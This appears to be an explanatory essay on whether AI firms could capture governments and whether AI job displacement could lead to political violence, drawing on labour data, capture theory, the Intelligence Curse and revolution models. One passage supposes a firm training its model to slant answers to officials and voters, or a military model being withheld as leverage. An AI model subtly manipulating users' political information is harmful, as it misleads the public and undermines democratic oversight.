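# AI firms' capture of government and the risk of violent conflict over economic disruption

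## What the two risks are and how they connect

Two political risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often appear together in public debate. One is that the few companies behind the most capable AI systems gain enough money and leverage to make governments serve their interests. The other is that AI takes away livelihoods so quickly and widely that populations and elites use force against each other. The two are combined in a single story in which firms grow rich on work that people used to do and spend part of that wealth on influencing the state. In this story, the state then fails the people who lost out, and they turn to violence.

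*Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, published in the Hindustan Times in the first half of 2026, gives a short version of this argument. It argues that income may go mostly or entirely to the owners of capital, that severe disruption to people's security and status could bring "widespread unrest, even revolution", and that governments should tax concentrated profits before the recipients become too powerful. Its main precedent is the "China shock". Perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because of China's entry into world trade. That is no more than American employers lay off in a typical month, but the losses helped carry Donald Trump to the presidency and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s. The precedent supports only part of the argument, because a modest loss of work did produce a large political reaction, but that reaction came through elections and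 trade policy rather than widespread unrest or revolution.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, lists power concentration and mass unemployment as separate "systemic" risks, meaning harms that arise from AI's place in economies and institutions and don't require any one system to malfunction. It is better to start by treating the two separately, because the account linking them combines several claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

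### The chain

For the whole story to come true, six things have to happen:

1. AI wealth and capability gather in a few firms.
2. Those firms capture parts of the state.
3. Displacement spreads: people lose jobs, hours or wages because AI does the work.
4. The captured state withholds relief and redress.
5. Grievance becomes violence.
6. The violence spreads, meets repression or forces reform.

Most of these steps can happen without the others. Firms can become enormous and still fail to get what they want from a legislature. Capture doesn't require job losses, since a company can obtain a lenient safety rule or protection from lawsuits at full employment. Displacement doesn't require concentration, because if dozens of firms sold cheap and near-identical AI, employers could still replace staff with it, and the gains would go to the employers and their customers. A government may refuse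 relief without any AI firm's influence, because it is deadlocked, in debt or opposed to welfare on principle. Violence can precede the economic damage, since people act on fears as well as losses; the attacks linked to AI in 2026 took place in economies without mass unemployment. Only the final step strictly needs the one before it, and even there a government may reform or repress before any violence occurs.

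The combined scenario is therefore less likely than any of its parts. Its probability is the product of six conditional probabilities, one for each link given the links before it. As an illustration, someone who put every link at 70% would have to put the whole scenario at about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power). Their estimate of violence over AI in general must be higher, because violence can also arise without all six links. A dispute over a data centre can turn violent even if AI firms haven't captured the government. A small group could also seize power illegitimately by using AI in place of human supporters, known as an AI-enabled coup, without any mass protest by unemployed people.

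The two risks connect mainly because displacement gives people a grievance and capture may close the lawful ways of settling it. Displacement can in turn make capture easier by lowering the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive, which leaves the owners of AI with more to spend on politics. Displacement also weakens strikes, since workers whom an employer no longer needs gain little by walking out. Workers could therefore lose some means of redress for economic reasons alone, even without capture.

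### Capture, elites and redress

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An agency that let AI firms write the safety tests for their own products, and then approved the products, might be captured. State capture is broader than control of one agency or rule, because private firms shape the state's laws and institutions to their advantage. The difference matters a good deal for the risk of violence. If only the AI safety regulator is captured, workers still have unemployment benefits, the courts and a vote, and it would take something close to state capture to deny them these.

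To show that AI firms have captured government, one has to show both that their pressure changed policy and that the public lost by it. Lobbying and election spending aren't enough to establish capture, even when firms get what they want, because sometimes they persuaded officials or officials already wanted the same thing. Public harm is usually harder to show than the firms' effect on policy, because people disagree about what good AI policy would be.

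The elites in this account are the people who own or control the leading AI firms and the senior officeholders allied with them. That alliance could break. If a president nationalised an AI company, for example, this would split the elite into two sides, and displaced workers might then gain a powerful ally on one of them.

Redress is a lawful way to have a harm stopped or put right, such as a vote, a court case, a strike or a benefit. Americans could still seek it through elections in late 2026. Anger over the cost of living was one reason voters heavily defeated the governing Republicans in the November midterms and gave Democrats full control of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). A new majority does not in itself provide relief, and the result should not be read as a verdict on AI. But it is evidence that American voters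 could still punish a government over their living standards.

### What "violent conflict" covers

Writers on AI use "violent conflict", "unrest" and "civil war" loosely. Political violence is force or threats against people or property for a political end, and its forms differ enormously in scale.

| Form | What happens | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone menaces a person or a building for a political end | None; researchers count incidents |
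| Lone attack | One person, or a tiny cell, uses force | No minimum of deaths |
| Riot | A crowd fights or destroys property with little organisation | No minimum of deaths |
| Insurgency | An organised armed group fights the state over time | Often 25 battle deaths in a year |
| Civil war | The state and an organised group inside it fight on a large scale | Usually 1,000 battle deaths |
| Coup | A small group seizes state power illegally | None; some coups kill nobody |

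The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish register that many statistical studies rely on, classifies fighting as an armed conflict if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, and as a war if it causes at least 1,000. Some scholars of civil war instead require 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict, which includes long, low-level wars that the annual threshold excludes. The Uppsala researchers list killings of unarmed protesters by soldiers separately from battle deaths. A country could therefore suffer murderous repression without being recorded as having a civil war.

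Evidence about one form of conflict is a poor guide to another. One person with a grievance can carry out a petrol bomb attack with little preparation. A civil war requires recruits, weapons, money and usually somewhere to hide from the army, while a coup requires people close to state power but hardly any public anger. An increase in threats against AI executives would be bad news, but only weak evidence that civil war was near.

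### The size of the firms at the end of 2026

Concentration is the link between the two risks with the firmest numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest base offering on record. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion including all shares still to be issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with roughly $70 billion due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

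OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has similar ambitions but is in a less comfortable position. It ended November with $50 billion of annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to people familiar with the matter in the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Press reports in late September had put the figure near $70 billion, but that included gross revenue from partnerships with other companies, according to an unnamed source in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Annualised revenue can therefore vary widely depending on what is counted. OpenAI's computing commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion.

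The spending is also visible in American data-centre construction, which reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace of a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*.

Fewer people control the large AI companies than own them. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, The Tech Portal reports, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote either group. Natalia Renta of Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, argues more broadly that a few individuals, not just a few companies, are gaining control of AI. She notes in *Who Will Control AI?* (2025) that Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the voting power at Meta and that Delaware, Nevada and Texas have been competing to offer corporate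 insiders more favorable laws. The large companies also own stakes in each other. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing.

None of this is political power yet. The figures also weaken the fear of an unassailable monopoly, since OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with a younger rival and Anthropic's shares dipped below their offer price before recovering. But rivals can want the same things from a government. Companies that owe hundreds of billions for computing capacity, and whose sales may disappoint, have a strong motive to seek contracts, guarantees and light regulation. This motive is an inference from their accounts. Evidence that they act on it, or succeed, would have to come from the political record.

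### Jobs at the end of 2026

Mass displacement has not happened. American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025. But the Los Angeles Times reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs, 178,000 people left the labour force, and hourly wages grew 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Retirements and the government's immigration crackdown have shrunk the supply of workers, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low. For now, AI investment is also creating manual work in factories and on building sites.

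The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll processor ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", roughly the extent to which a language model could do the tasks involved. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups rose by about 10%. The headline result is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones.

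The same measure was 15% in the data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and the three economists report no evidence of economy-wide displacement. They acknowledge that some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and that it shrinks when they control for education and is weaker in national surveys. They present the results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

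Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the damage in unemployment instead and found none. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of earlier years, because new graduates enter the job market in summer and push their unemployment rate up by nearly two percentage points. The rate did not spike in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was almost two points higher when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

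Both results can be true. A graduate whom no software firm will hire may take a job in a shop or a hospital office, so payroll records show one fewer young programmer while the household survey counts the graduate as employed. A survey that reaches relatively few recent graduates can also miss a moderate effect, so the absence of a significant rise in unemployment does not prove that there was none. On the evidence so far, AI may well be making certain careers harder to enter, but it has not produced visible mass unemployment among graduates.

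Remote work is a serious rival explanation for even the narrower claim. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work, which makes inexperienced staff harder to train. Fairlie and Wu found some support for this view, as unemployment in 2026 was somewhat higher in occupations that allow remote work. However, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors find the declines concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than as an aid, a pattern that remote work would not obviously produce.

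Figures from other countries show a similar pattern but don't establish its cause. In South Korea, the number of employed people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 94% of the fall was in industries with high exposure to AI, according to central-bank figures in IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Employment of Koreans in their fifties rose in those industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the early evidence as mixed. It cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that find no discernible overall effect, but also sharp falls in demand for some freelance writing and translation.

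How jobs are lost may matter as much to the chain as how many are lost. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors trace the gap mainly to reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Unlike several hundred workers laid off when a town's factory closes, people who miss out on jobs that were never advertised have no specific event or employer to blame, and they do not know one another. That could slow the growth of organised anger, although governments cannot count on educated young people with blocked careers to stay quiet.

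### The evidence on the other links

Concentration and displacement can be measured monthly, but the remaining links have to be studied in other ways. Formal political models set out when a firm benefits from capturing government and when a majority benefits from revolting. They are good for exposing hidden assumptions, but they cannot establish whether those assumptions hold in a particular country. Historical cases show whole sequences, from grievance through violence to repression or reform. However, towns that rioted are better documented than those that did not, and past machines still needed many workers, which limits the comparison with AI.

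Cross-country statistics correct for selective memory by including cases where no unrest followed. They estimate how often, on average, falling incomes or lost jobs precede unrest, but their data come from economies that AI had not yet affected and that were often much poorer than the countries where AI firms operate. Surveys and experiments study people living today and can isolate the effect of a single message or fear. But what people tell an interviewer about violence is a poor guide to what they will do, because even a sincere answer requires no risk or sacrifice.

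The record of AI firms' political spending and of the laws passed or blocked is the most direct test of capture, though nobody can observe what the legislature would have done without the money. Attacks on AI companies and their staff prove that some people will resort to violence, but the cases are few, and the attackers' motives often have little to do with jobs. Worked-out scenarios are the only way to examine the complete chain before it happens. They can reveal a missing or implausible step, but a detailed scenario tends to feel more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

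## How firms could capture a government: the theory

A few companies can prevail over the interests of a whole population without bribing anyone. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each stand to gain a lot tend to organise, while large groups whose members each stand to lose a little usually don't. The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government agencies in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971).

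### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

Suppose a new rule transfers $5 billion a year from the American public to five AI firms. It might shield them from lawsuits, so that the people their products harm bear the cost. On average, each firm gains $1 billion a year, while each of the country's roughly 260 million adults loses about $19.

Whether the rule is worth fighting over depends on how much someone has at stake and how much their effort changes the odds. If a firm spends $10 million on lobbyists and this raises the chance of getting the rule by two percentage points, the firm gains $20 million on average from the first year alone (0.02 × $1 billion). An adult whose letter to Congress lowers that chance by one in a million gains about two thousandths of a cent, which is less than the value of the time it takes to find out that the rule exists.

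Adults could pool their efforts, but each would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so most would leave it to others. If one adult in a thousand gave the full $19, the campaign would have $5 million. The firms could spend fifty times as much with a twentieth of one year's gain. Each firm may also be tempted to let the others pay, but five firms can easily see who isn't contributing, and each firm's $1 billion share of the gain is enough for it to act alone.

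Stigler added that industries often want regulation. In a passage that Hellman and Kaufmann's *State Capture in Transition* quotes as a starting point, he wrote that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He also held that the industry gains less than everyone else loses. If the rule above cost the public $8 billion instead of $5 billion, each adult's loss would rise to about $31, still too little to make many people organise.

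Creating a strong regulator therefore doesn't by itself prevent capture. Imagine an agency that licenses powerful AI models, with tests and paperwork costing $50 million per licence. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would keep many start-ups out of the market. The large firms might welcome such an agency and then try to write its tests. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that rules for models above a fixed technical threshold will come to cover smaller firms as the technology advances, including some that can't comply. He would prefer governments to authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Competition among certifiers would make it less useful to capture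 any one of them. But firms may choose a lenient certifier, which is why Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". The legal protection is also a valuable favour to firms. These problems don't make having no regulator safer, since firms can also lobby against rules.

Someone who loses a $60,000 job has far more reason to act than someone who loses $19, and a union or an ambitious politician can gain by organising people who have lost such jobs. Olson's logic therefore explains much better how firms might win an obscure rule on liability or safety testing than how they could get a government to abandon millions of unemployed people. Other industries can resist too, since a newspaper group or an insurer that stands to lose hundreds of millions of dollars can afford its own lobbyists.

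The AI firms are also rivals. If a rule would give one of them $3 billion at the expense of the other four, those four together have as much reason to oppose it as the first has to support it. Firms should therefore get their way more often on questions where their interests coincide, such as liability, taxes and electricity supply, than on questions that divide them, such as whether companies may publish models for anyone to download. This rivalry helps the public only when at least one powerful firm wants what the public wants.

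### Influence, corruption and capture

The best-known attempt to measure capture, *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), covers countries that left communism around 1990. It distinguishes three kinds of relationship between firms and officials by what the firm changes, whether it pays for the change and who gets most of the benefit.

| Relationship | What the firm does | Private payments to officials? | Who mainly gains |
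|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Shapes laws and rules through its size, state ownership or regular contact with officials | No | The firm |
| Administrative corruption | Changes how officials apply existing rules | Yes | Corrupt officials |
| State capture | Shapes the laws and rules themselves | Yes | The firm and the officials |

In 1999, the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development interviewed managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. They asked how far six practices affected each business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal judgments and commercial judgments, the mishandling of central-bank funds, and illicit payments to political parties. Researchers used the share of firms reporting a significant effect, averaged across the six practices, as an index of capture for each country. Because this index depends partly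 on what managers suspect about other companies, the researchers also identified "captor firms", which reported making such payments themselves.

In the eleven high-capture countries, which included Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms. But overall, businesses in these countries grew about ten percentage points less over three years than those in low-capture countries. Where capture was rare, firms that paid gained little or nothing. Some of these correlations have other possible explanations. For example, an aggressive company may both bribe and grow quickly, and a badly run state may both tolerate bribery and hold back business.

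The firms that captured governments were typically new private companies. Large firms from the communist era already had influence through their ties to the state, and newcomers paid officials to catch up, often because the courts didn't protect their property. Competition between firms was therefore one cause of capture. Something similar could happen in AI, where young companies are challenging older technology groups with long-established government contacts, though new AI firms in America don't need to pay bribes to protect their property.

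Under the definitions used in 2000, lawful lobbying by an AI company counts as influence, not state capture. Hellman and Kaufmann later argued that capture can also be legal, since a group that controls lawmaking also controls what counts as a crime, and they gave lobbying and campaign finance as examples. Dávid-Barrett's definition also does not mention bribes. This wider meaning suits AI firms better but is harder to measure, because managers can report bribes, while it is much less clear when persuasion becomes undue.

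Rich democracies may not be exempt from capture. In a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, capture in the wider sense looked low in Scandinavia and much higher in many other countries, including the United States. GSDRC's *Is state capture coming to the United States* cites Elon Musk's influence in the recent US election campaign as a reason for concern. However, Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could lower their capture index by 15 to 30 percentage points. A free press and competitive elections should make capture harder in America than it was in post-communist Ukraine.

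### Expertise that only the firms have

Officials can't write sensible rules for a technology they don't understand, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems understand it best. They know what went into the training data, which tests a model failed and how customers misuse it. Ball says that only the developers could take primary responsibility for jobs such as checking training data for security flaws and watching for illicit requests. An agency that gets its facts from the firms may gradually adopt their view of which risks are serious and which rules are practical, even without bribery.

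This route to capture depends on outsiders being unable to check what they hear. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, give the example of OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, hardware or training data of GPT-4. The problem is worse for systems that a company keeps for its own use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect firms to use their most advanced AI internally first, and perhaps never release it. They point out that the public knows very little about such use, and fear that it could let a company build up economic and political power before any government noticed.

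A government can block this route by employing its own testers and giving them a legal right to examine models, including unreleased ones. Rivals can expose false claims about what is technically possible, and academics can study models that anyone can download. Salaries are a harder problem. AI firms can pay skilled people far more than a ministry can, and officials who hope to work for a firm may not want to offend it.

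The clearest sign of capture by this route would be an agency that kept to a company's position after independent tests had contradicted it.

### Public services and armed forces that run on a firm's models

A government department that replaces staff with one company's AI gradually becomes dependent on that company. It redesigns its procedures around the model, loses the people who used to do the work and stores years of records in a format that suits the supplier. The supplier can then charge more than a rival would, by almost as much as it would cost the department to switch. If switching would cost $2 billion, the supplier can charge almost $2 billion extra over the life of the contract. It could instead ask for a favour, such as a lenient rule or the end of an investigation.

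Governments may depend on AI firms for much more than clerical work. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that agencies increasingly rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the law on delegated powers and judicial review still assumes that humans make the decisions. If no official can explain why a model refused a benefit claim, the department may need the supplier's help to defend the refusal in court.

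An army would be more vulnerable to pressure from an AI supplier than a benefits office, because it can't spend two years changing suppliers during a war. A firm that ran a military model on its own servers could refuse to support an operation or withhold an update. But this leverage depends on the firm being able to carry out its threat, and a government at war may be able to compel it to continue or seize its equipment. The firm may also need the contract as badly as the army needs the model. The most likely result is therefore better terms for the firm and some reluctance to regulate it, rather than control of the government, let alone an AI-enabled coup.

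Governments can limit their dependence by using two suppliers, keeping copies of the models on their own machines and retaining staff who can do essential work by hand. These measures cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes them easy to cut.

### Control over the information officials and voters receive

A company that trains an AI model has some control over what the model says when a minister's adviser asks it to summarise the case for a new tax on computing, or when a voter asks which candidate has the better plan for jobs. The company could train the model to put arguments against regulation first or to leave out an inconvenient study. Each answer might differ only slightly from a fair one, but the slant would affect millions of conversations that no journalist sees. The company might also learn officials' plans from their questions.

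Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list five kinds of power that AI can redistribute: economic, authoritative, physical, epistemic and narrative. Broadly, epistemic power concerns what people know, and narrative power concerns the stories they use to understand it. These two kinds would amount to capture only if one firm, or several with the same bias, supplied a large part of what people read, the bias went unnoticed, and it changed decisions. Experiments on persuasion can test the last condition.

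Competition is a better safeguard here than elsewhere, because a user can ask two chatbots the same question within a minute. It would fail where all the AI firms shared an interest, such as in their own taxes. Auditors could ask models matched questions about the AI firms and other industries, then compare the answers. Newspapers and broadcasters would also still reach many chatbot users.

AI may also weaken governments' control of information. Singh and Reuel note that AI tools could help people in repressive countries get around propaganda, though a company could equally help a government spread it.

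### Tax revenue and growth that depend on a few firms

A government may regulate a company lightly even if the company hasn't asked it to. If a few AI firms account for much of a country's investment and stock-market gains, ministers will hesitate to pass a law that could frighten investors before an election. The firms can also threaten to leave. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and argue that such dependence could let AI firms deter strict oversight merely by mentioning relocation. But that figure covers the whole technology industry, and it shows only that Singapore is exposed to such pressure, not that anyone has captured its government.

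A company's threat to leave is strongest before it builds anything. Once it has spent billions of dollars on data centres, it can't move them, so the government can raise taxes or tighten rules with less fear of losing them. A company also can't take its customers with it, so a large market such as the United States or the European Union can require any company that wants to sell there to follow its rules, wherever its head office is. Smaller countries, and American states competing for data centres, have less bargaining power unless they agree on common terms.

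### The Intelligence Curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider the extreme case of dependence on AI revenue. They give two reasons why powerful institutions invest in ordinary people. People generate profits and taxes through their work, and they affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. A state that relies on its citizens' work therefore has a reason to pay for schools, roads, courts and some protection against misfortune, because these make citizens more productive. Workers who produce something valuable can in turn demand higher wages and better government.

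In a rentier state, the government instead gets most of its money from a resource such as oil. This income is largely "rent", meaning it comes from controlling something scarce rather than from the population's work. The rulers need engineers, a pipeline and a port, but educating everyone else brings them little extra revenue. Many such countries have grown slowly and kept most of their people poor, a pattern known as the resource curse.

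Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most human work to create the same incentives everywhere. Such AI requires enormous capital, and a few companies and countries are likely to control it. Employers would stop hiring people who cost more than the machines. Income tax would shrink, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and their largest customers. Governments would no longer have a financial reason to train people whom nobody will employ, and a country that taxes its AI firms to fund a basic income may fall behind one that doesn't. People without wages would also matter less as consumers, and the economy would shift towards what the owners of AI want, such as more land, more computers or a colony on Mars.

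Drago and Laine believe the effect would be stronger than that of oil. A wise ruler has a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI doesn't run out. Oil states also need human soldiers and clerks, whom AI and robots might replace. Drago and Laine respond to the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that governments would no longer have a reason to fund the schools, despite that demand.

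Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if rich countries' budgets became more like those of oil states, with AI firms supplying the revenue that oil does. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Rich countries are still far from depending on AI firms to that degree. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and AI firms paid only part of that.

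### Testing the oil analogy

Norway is the obvious exception. It has put oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and ranks among the best places to live. Drago and Laine accept this but stress that Norway had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption before it found oil. They cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. If the same holds for AI, today's established democracies have better prospects than the word "curse" implies, provided their institutions remain sound until the wealth from AI arrives.

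Autocracies with similar oil income have also turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think such differences arise largely because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that this pressure would work under advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and a ruler could later withdraw any concessions.

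Scholars also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. A country may depend on oil because bad government prevented other industries from growing, so the dependence may be a result of bad government rather than its cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past over a long period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken over the industry from foreign companies and were collecting the profits themselves. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader on the web forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for their contrast to prove anything about institutions.

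If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the rent. Private shareholders own today's leading AI firms, so AI may resemble oil before nationalisation more than after it. Most countries have no leading AI firm and would be more like oil importers. They would lose income-tax revenue as AI replaced their workers, while the profits went to American or Chinese companies. Their governments might want to help people but be unable to afford it.

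The Intelligence Curse and capture by firms are separate theories, and in one respect they conflict. Drago and Laine describe a state that is rich from taxing AI and neglects its people because it no longer needs their work. But AI firms that had captured a state would presumably use their power to pay less tax. The state would then still depend on taxes from workers, for as long as there were any, and would have an interest in keeping them employed. Either mechanism could lead a government to neglect the unemployed, but the remedies differ, because limits on lobbying would do little if the government had its own reasons to ignore its citizens.

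The weakest step in the argument is the claim that governments will neglect people who are no longer economically useful. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, though most no longer work and won't repay the money. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. As long as elections are fair and governments obey the results, people can still influence the state through their votes after it stops needing their work. Drago and Laine regard democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their remedies include strengthening it, preventing AI catastrophes and spreading AI's capabilities widely so that individuals remain productive. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response on a personal blog, argues that voting and elected representatives would not be enough and proposes permanent citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. The example of pensioners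 is reassuring but not conclusive, because they have never had to rely on their votes against a ruling group that could also do without workers and soldiers.

### Governments that capture firms

Unlike AI firms, the state has courts, police and an army. Singh and Reuel argue that governments and AI companies may each strengthen or weaken the other, and they criticise the common picture of a contest that only one side can win. A government can break up a company, restrict its supply of chips, require outside safety tests or cut it off from the electricity grid. Disconnection becomes a stronger threat as the industry grows, since forecasters expect data centres worldwide to use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their recent consumption.

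Low capture by firms in the post-communist survey was not necessarily good news. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low on the index, but Hellman and colleagues thought this was probably because the countries' authoritarian governments dominated a small private sector, leaving firms too weak to capture anything. Later scholars have accordingly broadened the concept to include political leaders and parties as possible captors of the state, according to a retrospective published by R4D, a development organisation.

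Russia shows how quickly power can shift from firms back to the state. In July 2000, Vladimir Putin told the country's leading oligarchs that they had largely formed the state themselves and shouldn't "blame the mirror", a remark Hellman and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. Within five years, Putin's government had jailed Russia's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and broken up his oil company, Yukos. Khodorkovsky's wealth had bought influence over officials and legislators but couldn't protect him from prosecutors who answered to the president.

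An American government would face obstacles that Putin did not, including independent judges, shareholders who can sue and engineers who can resign. It could still gain considerable control over AI firms by lawful means, such as large contracts, emergency powers or part-ownership in return for a bailout. Displaced workers wouldn't necessarily benefit. A state that owned the AI firms would collect the rents directly, as oil states did after nationalisation, and could use the technology for policing as well as for welfare. If it also stopped answering to voters, it would come closer to the rentier state that Drago and Laine fear than a government that merely taxed private AI firms would.

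## How economic disruption could turn into violence: the theory

Most people could end up with little share in the profits of AI, whether firms or the state collect them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of what excluded people might do and how elites would respond, which they developed to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that the elites did so to prevent revolution. The timing of some reforms fits. The English Swing riots of 1830 came before the Reform Act of 1832. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands.

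### The revolution constraint

Acemoglu's (2026) MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, start with a country of two classes. The rich are a share *d* of the population, receive a share *t* of all income and hold political power. The poor majority can't vote but can revolt. In the basic model, a revolt always succeeds. The rich lose everything and the poor divide the economy equally, but the fighting permanently destroys a share *m* of what the economy produces.

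If average income is 1, each poor person has (1 − *t*)/(1 − *d*) without a revolt and (1 − *m*)/(1 − *d*) after one. The second amount is larger when *t* is greater than *m*, so the majority gains from a revolt when the rich take more than the fighting would destroy. This condition is called the revolution constraint.

Suppose average income is $100,000, the rich are 5% of the population and a revolt would destroy 60% of output. Each poor person would have about $42,100 after a revolt. If the rich receive 40% of income, each poor person already has about $63,200 and would lose by revolting. If the rich receive 75%, each poor person has only $26,300, and a revolt would raise that by 60%. The United States is well short of a 75% share, since most estimates give the top 5% of Americans about a third of national income before tax.

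Elites facing a revolt can try to prevent it by redistributing income. In the model, they tax all income at one rate and divide the revenue equally among everyone. The lowest rate that prevents revolt is (*t* − *m*)/(*t* − *d*), which here is 0.15/0.70, or about 21%. This reduces the rich's share of national income from 75% to 60%, a loss of one fifth.

The rich could also use repression, which in this model always works but costs everyone the same fraction of their income. If that fraction is under 20%, the rich do better by repressing than by paying.

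| Outcome when the rich receive 75% of income | Each poor person has | Each rich person has |
|---|---|---|
| No tax and no revolt | $26,300 | $1,500,000 |
| Revolt | $42,100 | $0 |
| 21% tax, shared equally | $42,100 | $1,200,000 |
| Repression costing 5% of income | $25,000 | $1,425,000 |

Elites would pay at most (*t* − *m*)/*t* of their income for repression, and this fraction rises with inequality. If the rich received 90% of income, they would give up as much as a third of their share to avoid redistribution. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) concludes that countries with middling inequality are the most likely to become democratic. Where inequality is low, elites can prevent unrest with modest transfers, and where it is very high, they would rather pay an army to suppress unrest than share their income.

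Real revolts often fail. An extension of Acemoglu's model could assume that a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and that failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolt is then worthwhile only if *p* × (1 − *m*) is greater than 1 − *t*. In the example, *p* has to be above 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. The odds also determine how much elites have to concede. If rebels have an 80% chance of success, a 10% tax is enough to satisfy them, but if their chance falls to 62.5%, elites needn't pay anything. Elites therefore gain from worsening the rebels' odds even if nobody was about to revolt.

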